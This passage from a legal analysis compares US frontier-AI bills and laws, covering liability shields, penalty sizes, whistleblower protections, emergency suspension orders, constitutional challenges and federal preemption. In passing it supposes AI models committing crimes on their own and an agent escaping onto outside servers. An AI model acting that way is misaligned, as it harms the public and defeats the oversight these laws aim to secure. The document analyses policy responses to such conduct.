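| "Affirmative defense" | SB 813, March 2025 | The developer proves certification and wins |
| "Rebuttable presumption" | SB 813, as amended in spring 2025 | Her evidence overcomes the presumption, and she wins |
| "Relevant to, but not conclusive of" | SB 813, as enacted | The jury considers the audit but can still find for her |
| "Shall not be held liable" | SB 3444 | The developer wins if the harm is catastrophic, it was not reckless and it met the publication terms |
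| "Strictly liable" | ARCH Act | If the harm is catastrophic, she wins without having to prove carelessness |

### Immunity in return for a published plan

State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. In April, Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that OpenAI supported the bill. It returned to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May without passing (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The legislature approved SB 315, which requires audits and contains no liability shield.

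Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A critical harm involves at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from certain weapons or from crimes that a model commits on its own. The shield therefore protects a developer only when the harm is very large. If Alder's carelessness led to 99 deaths and no other serious injuries, the families could sue for negligence, but at 100 deaths the shield would bar their claims. In the case with 150 deaths, the families would receive nothing from either developer unless they could show recklessness or a failure to publish the required documents.

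Those conditions are easy to meet. The protocol needs only "a high-level summary" of subjects such as testing and security, and the bill does not require the tests to be good. The developer must have followed its protocol "prior to the release of the frontier model", so a company that promised to monitor its model for weapons requests could stop the day after release and keep its immunity. Replacing those words with "until the date of the harm" would fix this. A developer can also skip both documents if it does not reasonably foresee that the new model's capabilities or risks will differ materially from those of a model it has already evaluated.

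A developer that has produced a similar protocol can also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's code of practice, or by agreeing to give a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The bill does not require the developer to then follow the code or act on the agency's findings. A developer that makes either agreement "shall be deemed to have complied with subsection (a)". Subsection (a) also excludes reckless developers, so a reckless developer could argue that its agreement satisfies that condition too. A judge would probably answer that nobody "complies" with a condition about state of mind, but the drafters could have avoided the argument by citing only the two paragraphs on publication.

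The bill also accepts compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework, so a company that followed California's SB 53 could have gained an immunity in Illinois that California does not grant.

### What a shield could reasonably offer

The strongest case for shields is that careful developers need to know in advance what will protect them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that any liability regime for frontier AI would in practice become strict liability. After a disaster, a jury can nearly always find some precaution the developer did not take. The paper also compares AI with electricity, since nobody sues the power company when a customer misuses its product. That comparison works better for open weights than for a hosted model, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can see dangerous requests and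 refuse them.

Shields can also keep useful products on the market. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that vaccine development flourished after Congress protected manufacturers from many lawsuits. But Congress also created a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, to compensate people injured by vaccines. Neither SB 3444 nor the original SB 813 included such a fund, so people injured by a model would have borne the losses its developer was shielded from.

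*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* describes proposals that combine the two approaches. Companies that meet a government certification standard would be protected from most lawsuits, uncertified AI would be subject to strict liability, and insurance would be compulsory. A drafter could also limit how much a compliant developer owes without removing its duty to pay. For example, a developer that followed its independently verified framework "shall not be liable for more than the insurance that this Act requires it to carry", while one that did not would have no cap. Victims would have a claim in either case, and the developer would have a strong financial reason to keep following its framework after release.

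## How are the duties enforced?

A developer that breaks a duty to publish, report or tell the truth usually faces a civil penalty, which a court orders it to pay to the government. People injured by a model must bring their own claims for damages. The FRONTIER Act would add a much stronger tool, an emergency order that takes a model out of use.

### A report filed 30 days late

The penalty clause of California's SB 53, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers four failures by a large frontier developer: not publishing or sending a required document, making a false or misleading statement, not reporting an incident as required, and not following its own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million "per violation". New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* lists the same failures but raises the maximum to $3 million for each violation after the first.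 Illinois uses New York's amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's maximums were originally much higher, and Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, links the cut to pressure from the technology industry.

Suppose a large frontier developer with $5 billion in yearly revenue reports a critical safety incident 30 days after each law's deadline. The table also includes the EU's AI Act, under which the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

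| Text | Maximum penalty | Share of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.02% |
| RAISE Act as amended, and Illinois act | $1 million, or $3 million if not the first violation | 0.02% or 0.06% |
| Original RAISE Act (repealed) | $10 million, or $30 million if not the first violation | 0.2% or 0.6% |
| FRONTIER Act | $30 million | 0.6% |
| EU AI Act | $150 million | 3% |

The company earns $1 million in less than two hours. The FRONTIER Act's figure is higher than California's because its $1 million maximum applies per day.

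The state penalty clauses don't define "violation", but a court would probably count a late report as one violation, not one for each day. New York's legislature has written daily penalties explicitly elsewhere. Another part of the RAISE Act charges $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, and the state's social media law (*N.Y. Gen. Bus. Law § 1103*) counts each day a company is late with a report. If each late day were a violation under the penalty clauses, a report 30 days late could cost $30 million in California and $88 million in New York ($1 million for the first day and $3 million for each of the other 29).

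Other cases are harder to count. If a framework omits three of the ten required subjects, the developer has published one defective document, but the attorney general could argue that each omission is a violation. "First" and "subsequent" are also unclear. A developer that files two late reports in the same month has committed a subsequent violation in the ordinary sense, but it would argue that the higher maximum is for companies that break the law again after a court has penalized them. A drafter who agrees with the developer's reading could write "a violation committed after a court has imposed a penalty under this section".

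Illinois may have no penalty for failing to hire an auditor, although the audit requirement is its most distinctive duty. Morrison Foerster's summary of the penalty clause lists publication, reporting, false statements and breaches of the framework, but not audits. A developer that hides an audit report could be penalized for failing to publish it, but the duty to publish begins only when the developer receives the report and runs for 30 days. Unless the clause covers more than the summary suggests, a developer that never hires an auditor could therefore argue that it owes no penalty.

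The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. The penalty clause in section 5 lists the subsections that a very large developer can be penalized for violating. It includes subsection (k), which only lets state attorneys general opt in, and omits subsection (l), which requires developers to keep their assessment records for five years. The drafters may have written (k) when they meant (l). As written, section 5 would impose no civil penalty on a developer that destroyed the records after a year, though the US Attorney General could still seek an injunction.

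The bill's general penalty in section 4 also applies to frontier developers of every size, unlike the state clauses. A startup with $20 million in revenue could owe $30 million for the same late report. A judge could impose much less, but the bill does not tie the amount to severity or give the judge any factors to weigh. The federal Clean Water Act, by comparison, directs courts to consider the seriousness of a violation, the money the violator gained, its past violations, its good faith and the effect of the penalty on its business.

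### What a fine can deter

Daily penalties work well against delay because each additional day increases the amount owed. Under a flat maximum, a developer that has already missed the deadline has less reason to hurry, although a court may treat a longer delay as more serious.

Neither kind of penalty works if officials never learn of the incident. A developer that estimates a 1-in-10 chance of discovery faces an expected penalty of at most $100,000 for concealing a first incident from California. Under the FRONTIER Act, the maximum penalty for concealing an incident for a year would be $365 million, so at the same odds the expected penalty could reach $36.5 million.

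The maximum state penalties for false statements are small compared with what a company could gain by lying. A company that exaggerates its safety testing to win a $50 million contract could pay California's maximum and keep most of the profit. Other laws punish some lies more severely. Knowingly making a material false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and listed companies that mislead investors face securities suits. SB 53's penalty is therefore most useful for public claims those laws don't cover, such as a misleading blog post from a private company.

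The state penalties do least to prevent a dangerous release, because releasing a dangerous model is not itself one of the four failures they punish. A developer that had promised in its framework not to release a model that could help make a weapon would break the law by releasing one. But if releasing the model two months early brought in $200 million, a $1 million penalty would hardly affect the decision. The penalty clauses in California and New York also provide only for monetary penalties, so an attorney general who wanted a court to halt the release would have to rely on more general laws against unlawful business practices.

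### Who may bring a case

In the three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, so enforcing them depends on that office having the staff and the will to act. New York and Illinois also expressly rule out private suits under their acts. After a hearing, agencies in those two states can themselves impose the $1,000 daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement.

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act lets the U.S. Attorney General and state attorneys general who have opted in sue. A state must normally notify the federal government before suing, and the U.S. Attorney General may intervene. If the U.S. Attorney General then files a separate suit over the same violations, the state's suit stops while the federal one is pending and resumes only if the court dismisses the federal claims "without a binding resolution on the merits".

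This avoids two trials over the same late report, but it also lets a federal administration protect a developer it favors from the states. The US Attorney General could sue, agree to a $50,000 penalty and have a judge approve the settlement, which would probably end the state's case as well. A drafter could let the state object to a settlement before the judge approves it.

Section 4 bars a state from suing over the same violations while an action by the US Attorney General is pending, but the rule has a wrong cross-reference. It describes the federal action as one "under subparagraph (A)", which authorizes suits by the states, so the bar would never apply if read literally. Section 5 repeats the rule with the correct reference, so a judge would have little trouble seeing what the drafters meant.

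### Employees who report violations

Officials will often depend on employees to tell them that a developer has hidden an incident or skipped a test. California's and Illinois's frontier AI laws protect employees who report such things. New York's does not, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower clause either. The larger June discussion draft had one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

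The Illinois act bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who discloses a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only a reasonable belief, even if it is mistaken. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who used it monthly updates, and report every quarter to officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

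The definition of a covered employee includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects a safety tester who reveals that the company skipped a promised virology test, but not an accountant who reports that the company paid for three weeks of testing and received one, or a sales engineer who reports that a customer's agent escaped onto outside servers. Defining the term as "any employee or contractor" would cover all three. The reasonable-belief requirement would still exclude invented complaints.

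General employment law fills some of these gaps. New York's labor law protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to the public. The accountant might therefore be better protected in New York, which has no AI whistleblower clause, than under the clause in Illinois. New York's frontier AI law still lacks the anonymous channel and the updates. The absence of a whistleblower clause from the FRONTIER Act matters more, because no general federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies.

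California lets a covered employee sue over retaliation for whistleblowing and recover attorney's fees. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Illinois's ban on private suits may cover its whistleblower clause. If it does, a dismissed employee would have to sue under the state's general whistleblower law or persuade the attorney general to take up her case.

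### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could issue a narrow order, such as one that leaves a model online but forbids the developer to answer virology questions from users whose identity it has not checked.

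The Secretary begins with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of the risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time. The order binds the developer as soon as the developer receives it. The table shows the latest dates if the developer asks for a hearing.

| Day | Step |
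|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order |
| 10 | The developer applies for a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary decides the application |
| 44 | The Secretary issues a final order, before the provisional one lapses on day 45 |
| 134 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |

To issue a final order, the Secretary must make a written finding with facts and reasons. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding. If the Secretary misses the 45-day limit, the model can return to use, and a second provisional order would require materially different facts. The developer can apply at any stage to have an order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

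The main weakness is that the bill defines "imminent" so loosely that even a small risk might qualify, as with IVO referrals. The same wording makes an order hard to lift. The Secretary must rescind it once the model "would not present an imminent catastrophic risk", but a capable model may always present some risk.

The rule on technical evidence gives the Secretary a reason not to publish methods for judging the risk. If the Secretary "has published methods", the final order must include an assessment that applies them. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish any, and a Secretary who has published none can issue orders without the assessment. A deadline for publishing the methods would correct this.

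No court can review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except on a claim that the law is unconstitutional. A Secretary could therefore suspend a model for 45 days, let the order lapse and avoid ordinary review. If all of the $5 billion company's revenue came from that model, the suspension would cost it about $616 million in sales. The bill could fix this by allowing review of an order that has lapsed, or by letting a judge hear an urgent challenge in the first week.

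The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must set a schedule within ten days, and the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn the order only if it is "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The judge must uphold a reasonable order even if they would have decided differently.

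Anyone bound by an order who violates it faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. That may not be enough, because the company in the example takes in $13.7 million a day, so the bill adds two stronger measures. If the government shows a violation, the court must issue an injunction without the usual proof of irreparable harm. A person who willfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, can also receive up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation, so an executive can't treat the penalty as just a business expense.

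The order also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. If the developer has already published the weights, a stranger who downloaded them can keep running the model. An order works best before release or on a model that runs only on the developer's own servers.

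### The only federal route

Section 8 is also "the exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, may restrict a frontier model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can ask the court to block any restriction imposed on that ground outside Section 8.

The government has already used another route, export controls. In June 2026, the Trump administration imposed them on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic blocked access for all users. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the administration gave no public explanation. Section 8 would have required a written basis for such an order, a notice to Congress within three days and a hearing if the company asked for one.

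But the exclusivity clause might not have stopped the export controls. It applies only if imminent catastrophic risk is the whole reason for a restriction or a substantial part of it. An administration could cite foreign espionage instead, or give no reason and leave the developer to prove the real one. The clause also does not cover serious risks that are not imminent, so an agency might defend a restriction by describing the danger as less urgent. A drafter could extend the clause to any restriction based on "the capabilities or safety" of a model, but would then have to list the export and national security powers that Congress wanted to keep.

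### The draft bill from Anthropic

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Quartz (2026) had reported in June that the company wanted the government to have legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments. The October draft grants a weaker form of that authority than the FRONTIER Act does.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, an order requires a risk that is foreseeable and imminent, meets California's thresholds for casualties or damage, and comes from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control. The Commerce Department must ask a federal court for the order because it cannot issue one itself.

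Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators who had examined the model. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

The difference matters most when the evidence is uncertain. If experts disagree about whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, the Secretary could suspend the model under the FRONTIER Act, and a judge would probably uphold the order as reasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay in use until the department had persuaded a judge. If the evidence were evenly balanced, the department would normally lose.

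Critics argue that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and Hashim reports that the draft also aims to prevent state legislatures and courts from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a model in use. That objection is a little too strong, because the department must prove an imminent catastrophe before the court can act. Still, a list of considerations that names only the drawbacks of blocking a model would help a developer's lawyers. Hashim also says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act, including in its provisions on company security and containment failures.

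Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, gave the company's reasons in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard", but not one so high that the government can never use the power. Cimino also compared the procedure with urgent cases in workplace safety, said the thresholds came from California law, and said the draft did not replace export controls or other national security powers. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the reported bar on action by other agencies, unless the draft has an exception for those powers.

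The company's fear of abuse is reasonable, particularly because it had lost two models to unexplained export controls four months earlier. The comparison with workplace safety is also accurate. As Mowshowitz notes, the Labor Department must ask a court to stop an imminent danger, and the judge can act without first notifying the employer. Mowshowitz replies that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. American law also has a precedent for this in mining, where a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out at once and the operator contests the order later.

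Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's clause on state law and said it was open to discussing the rest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported on 8 December that Dario Amodei had not read the draft and thought the team had gone beyond its task.

As a compromise, the law could let the Secretary suspend a model for ten days without going to court and require a judge's approval for any longer period. The government could then act on the day it learned of a danger, but a Secretary who wanted to punish a company would have to produce evidence within two weeks. The law would need to require the judge to weigh the harm of blocking the model against the harm of leaving it in use, including how reversible each harm is.

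## What can make a provision invalid or unenforceable?

A developer facing a penalty can deny that it broke the law, argue that the law is invalid, or do both. In the United States, a challenge to the law's validity would rely mainly on the Constitution or on preemption, in which the law of a higher level of government displaces state or local law.

### Vague wording

A court can strike down a law under the Constitution's guarantee of due process if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so vague that officials can enforce it against whomever they like. Judges tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses than in criminal laws or laws that restrict speech. Words such as "material" and "reasonable" in SB 53 would therefore probably survive a challenge for vagueness, especially because the developer writes most of the commitments it could be penalized for breaking.

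The superintelligence ban proposed by Sanders and Casar is more open to legal challenge, because it carries jail time and covers traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing rule for crimes that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to estimate the risk of an imagined typical crime. A jury deciding what a trait could lead to would have even less to guide it. Measurable thresholds and the word "knowingly" would make the ban easier to defend. The FRONTIER Act also provides for prison, but only for willfully violating an emergency order, which must describe exactly what it restricts.

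### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. A state can usually require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its product or service if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. If a law makes a company give opinions on a contested subject, a court may apply strict scrutiny, which few laws satisfy. The state must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

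In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California considered a law that required large social media companies to report to the attorney general how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies take positions on contested political questions. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce those parts of the law. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court objected to a law that made online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children, partly because it required the businesses to give opinions about that risk.

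The *NetChoice* ruling is the greater threat to frontier AI laws, because large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A developer could argue that the risk of its model helping someone make a pathogen is a matter of disputed opinion. The state would answer that the summary concerns a physical danger from the developer's own product, not what its users may say. It would add that SB 53 covers only assessments the developer has already made. The state's argument seems better, but the outcome is uncertain. Incident reports are easier to defend because they consist mostly of facts, such as a date and a short description.

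A requirement to "explain the model's effects on society" is open to challenge as compelled speech. A duty to "publish the result of each test for assistance with biological weapons" is safer because it calls for facts, but even factual disclosure requirements can lead to lawsuits. In December 2025, xAI challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law compels speech and takes trade secrets.

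### Burdens on interstate commerce

Courts infer from the Constitution's commerce clause that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses. A law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still fail if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, but that is hard to prove. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although most of the cost fell on farmers in other states.

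A state law is more open to challenge when it regulates something that happens entirely outside the state. California once required a royalty on resales of art anywhere in the country if the seller lived in California. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down the rule for sales in other states and left the rest in place. SB 53 would be open to a similar challenge if California applied it to a Texas lab that uses its model only in Texas. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act applies if anyone accessed the harmful model from the state, so one login from Vermont could make Vermont law apply to a disaster in Japan. A drafter could reduce the risk by limiting a duty to models that a developer "trains or operates in this state, or makes available to people in this state". For liability, the drafter could also require that the access in the state contributed to the harm.

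### Handing power to agencies and private bodies

Congress may let an agency fill in details if the statute gives it an "intelligible principle" to follow. The FRONTIER Act's criteria for raising thresholds would very likely meet this standard, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for giving an agency too much power since 1935. A clause letting the Under Secretary "regulate frontier AI in the public interest" would invite a challenge.

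Courts are more suspicious when a private body makes the rules. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that Congress had given a private horse-racing authority too much power, and Congress responded by letting the Federal Trade Commission change the authority's rules. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy program in which a private company did the calculations but a federal agency made the decisions.

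The independent verification organizations in the FRONTIER Act probably stay within this limit, because nothing in the bill clearly requires developers to carry out their recommendations. A duty to "implement each corrective action" would correct that weakness but strengthen the constitutional objection, because a private firm could then give binding orders to any developer, including a competitor's supplier. Letting developers appeal to the Under Secretary for a final decision would meet much of the objection.

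The Under Secretary's appointment could be open to constitutional challenge. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives lets the Secretary of Commerce appoint this official, but the Constitution allows department heads to appoint only "inferior" officers, whose work a superior directs. The bill gives the Under Secretary several powers without mentioning the Secretary's supervision. A court would probably infer that supervision, but adding "subject to the direction of the Secretary" would remove the doubt.

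### The FRONTIER Act's ban on state duties

Section 9 of the bill bars states and local governments from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three subjects:

- **risk transparency:** a developer's disclosure of how it manages catastrophic risk, its test results, and related facts about a model
- **outside auditing:** assessment or certification by anyone other than the developer, including access to weights or data for that purpose
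- **incident reporting:** reports to any government body about safety or security incidents involving an AI model

States keep their power over generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, rules for people and businesses that use or deploy AI, protections for minors, and rules on what state governments buy and use. The exception for deployment does not cover laws that impose substantive obligations on developers over training, evaluation or release.

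The word "new" is undefined. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they were in force before the federal law. A developer would reply that the ban applies when a state "enforces" a law as well as when it adopts one. The developer would also cite the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, which describes the clause as aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. "New" might also mean "additional to the federal duties", which would let a state enforce a duty identical to the federal one. Replacing "new" with "whether enacted before or after this Act" would settle the question of timing.

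The ban is broader than the federal duties, although according to the same summary the clause "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". The duties apply only to developers of frontier models, while the ban refers to any "AI model". A state therefore could not require incident reports from the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, and the federal law would not require them either. The state could argue that the ban covers only frontier models because the names of the three subjects include the word "frontier", but writing "frontier model" throughout would be safer.

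The ban would also take effect a year before the first federal frameworks are due, because it has no start date and so would apply from enactment. During that year, there might be no enforceable law requiring a framework.

Some parts of the state laws could survive. SB 53's whistleblower protections concern disclosures by employees, not developers, so they fall outside the three subjects on any natural reading. It is less clear whether the duty to comply with a published framework would survive. California could argue that complying with a framework is not "disclosure", and that it can therefore penalize developers for breaking frameworks they published under federal law.

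### Four state laws under three versions of preemption

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft, had a broader ban that would have displaced, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Development included setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning, and deciding before deployment whether a model met its safety thresholds. The draft exempted generally applicable laws and "post-deployment activities".

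Trahan has since proposed a third version. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that, according to a summary Trahan released on 19 November, this version changes section 9 to "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one. Trahan has not released the full text. The current bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it anyway.

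| State law | FRONTIER Act as introduced | June draft | Proposed floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's duty to report incidents | Probably displaced, unless "new" excludes it | Probably displaced, at least for incidents before deployment | Probably displaced, because it is slower and narrower |
| Illinois's audit duty | Almost certainly displaced | Probably displaced | Unclear |
| General negligence claim | Survives | Survives | Survives |
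| Strict liability act aimed only at AI developers | Probably survives | Probably displaced | Probably survives |

Illinois has a weaker argument than California over the word "new", because its audit duty does not begin until January 2028. If the federal standard is a floor that states may exceed, Illinois's position depends on how a court compares its law with the federal bill. The Illinois audit covers more, but the federal bill is stricter about conflicts of interest. A drafter should specify whether to compare the laws provision by provision or as a whole, and who makes that comparison.

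The exception for generally applicable laws protects an ordinary negligence claim. The hardest case would be a claim that a developer carelessly failed to publish its test results, because a verdict for the plaintiff would in effect create a duty to disclose. The claim should still survive, since the exception applies to the whole section.

A strict liability act like the ARCH Act targets AI developers, so it cannot use that exception. It does not need an exception, though, because Section 9 bans obligations only in the three subjects, and paying for harm is not among them. A developer might still argue that strict liability interferes with the federal test, which accepts a risk if the model's benefits outweigh it. In 1984 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument when it let a jury award punitive damages for plutonium contamination, although the federal government regulates nuclear safety.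 A sentence preserving "any state law that imposes liability for harm" would make the result more certain. The same act would be much more vulnerable under the June draft, because it bases liability on development itself.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains why courts would probably consider a state law's effect as well as its wording when deciding whether the draft bans it. When California banned the sale of meat from certain mistreated pigs, the Supreme Court held that the state was in effect regulating slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, a state rule about chatbots could count as regulating development if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock thinks the draft would have displaced several laws unrelated to catastrophes, including part of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

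The pig case also matters for section 9. Suppose a state bars hospitals from using a frontier model unless an outsider has audited its developer. A court would probably reject the rule because, although it formally applies to hospitals, its aim is to make developers hire auditors. If the state limited the rule to its own public hospitals, the exception for state procurement would give the rule a much better chance of surviving.

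### Overriding states without a statute

President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge such laws. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

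The order does not invalidate any state law. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department must identify a law, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must then block the law. Each suit needs a legal ground beyond a policy preference, such as a constitutional objection or a conflict with an existing federal statute.

Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination was the only state law that the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The department argued that the law violated equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups but allowed some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Colorado agreed not to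 enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains. The court did not rule, because Colorado replaced the law in May with a milder one based on notices. The suit may have hastened that change, though legislators were already trying to amend the law.

The FTC then proposed a policy statement describing a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). A policy statement does not bind courts, so the FTC would still have to show that the state law conflicts with a federal statute or valid regulation.

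In Minnesota, xAI challenged a ban on tools that make realistic nude images of people, arguing that the ban restricts speech. The Justice Department supported the company. On 4 September 2026 the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. Neither case tests a frontier safety law or has produced a final decision on the constitutional arguments.

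### Clauses that limit the damage

A severability clause provides that if a court strikes down one part of a law, the rest remains in force. It works best if each duty has its own subsection. A court could then remove a requirement to publish opinions about risk and keep the duty to report stolen model weights. If one sentence contained both duties, the court might have to rewrite it to save either, which judges avoid.

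The FRONTIER Act has no severability clause, but federal courts usually try to preserve the rest of a statute when they strike down part of it. If a court struck down the provisions on outside assessment but left section 9 in force, section 9 would still stop states from requiring audits that the federal government could no longer require. The drafters could prevent this by providing that section 9 "ceases to apply to any subject for which a court has held the corresponding federal duty invalid".

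Legislative findings explain why the legislature acted. They do not bind a court, but they can show the local benefits that a judge must weigh against burdens on commerce, or the interest that justifies a disclosure. Specific findings are more useful. "Emergency services need early notice of stolen model weights to prepare for their misuse" supports a reporting duty better than a general statement that AI is powerful. Careless findings can help a challenger. If a legislature declared that it wanted companies to "take a responsible public position on AI", it would be inviting the argument that succeeded in *X Corp.*

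Equivalence clauses accept compliance with another government's rule instead of the state's own. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, SB 53's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated rule then meets California's reporting duty by following it, and violates California law if it doesn't. This avoids duplicate reports while letting the state penalize a developer that breaks the federal rule, even if the federal government takes no action. Under section 9, whether California could impose that penalty would depend on the meaning of "new". California could argue that the obligation is not new because the developer already owed it.

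Clauses that recognize the European code of practice also need a way to end that recognition. If a state automatically accepted future versions of the code, the EU could weaken the state's law without a vote in the state legislature, and some state constitutions limit that kind of delegation. Accepting the code "as in force on 1 January 2027" and letting a state office approve later versions would avoid this problem.

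### One national rule or stronger state duties

Catastrophic risks cross state borders, and supporters of preemption argue that one set of duties would cost less and work better than fifty. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The figure also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of the three frontier laws, which share most of their definitions.

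Bullock makes a better case for federal rules. The federal government has far more money and technical expertise than any state, and the Commerce Department could write detailed audit standards, which Illinois gave no agency express power to do. Bullock would accept displacing state duties on transparency, audits and incidents in return for strong federal duties on the same subjects, but considered the June draft harmful overall because it went much further.

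Opponents fear that a federal law would freeze protection at its present level. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the June draft would turn the floor for state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States have passed several AI safety laws and Congress has passed none, which supports this concern. The FRONTIER Act's ban has no end date, so a state that learned from a disaster in 2030 could not require faster reports or better audits unless Congress changed the law. The danger would be greater if the Under Secretary wrote weak minimum standards or the Justice Department rarely enforced them.

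A federal floor would let states respond, but a developer might again have to follow several different rules. The added burden would be modest for incident reports, because a company can usually satisfy every state by meeting the shortest deadline and sending copies. It would be heavier for audits if states required incompatible methods. Congress could therefore set a floor for reporting but a single national method for audits, and bar states from imposing their own audit duties. That ban would take effect only once the federal audits had begun, and would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

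## What happens when one legislature adapts another's text?

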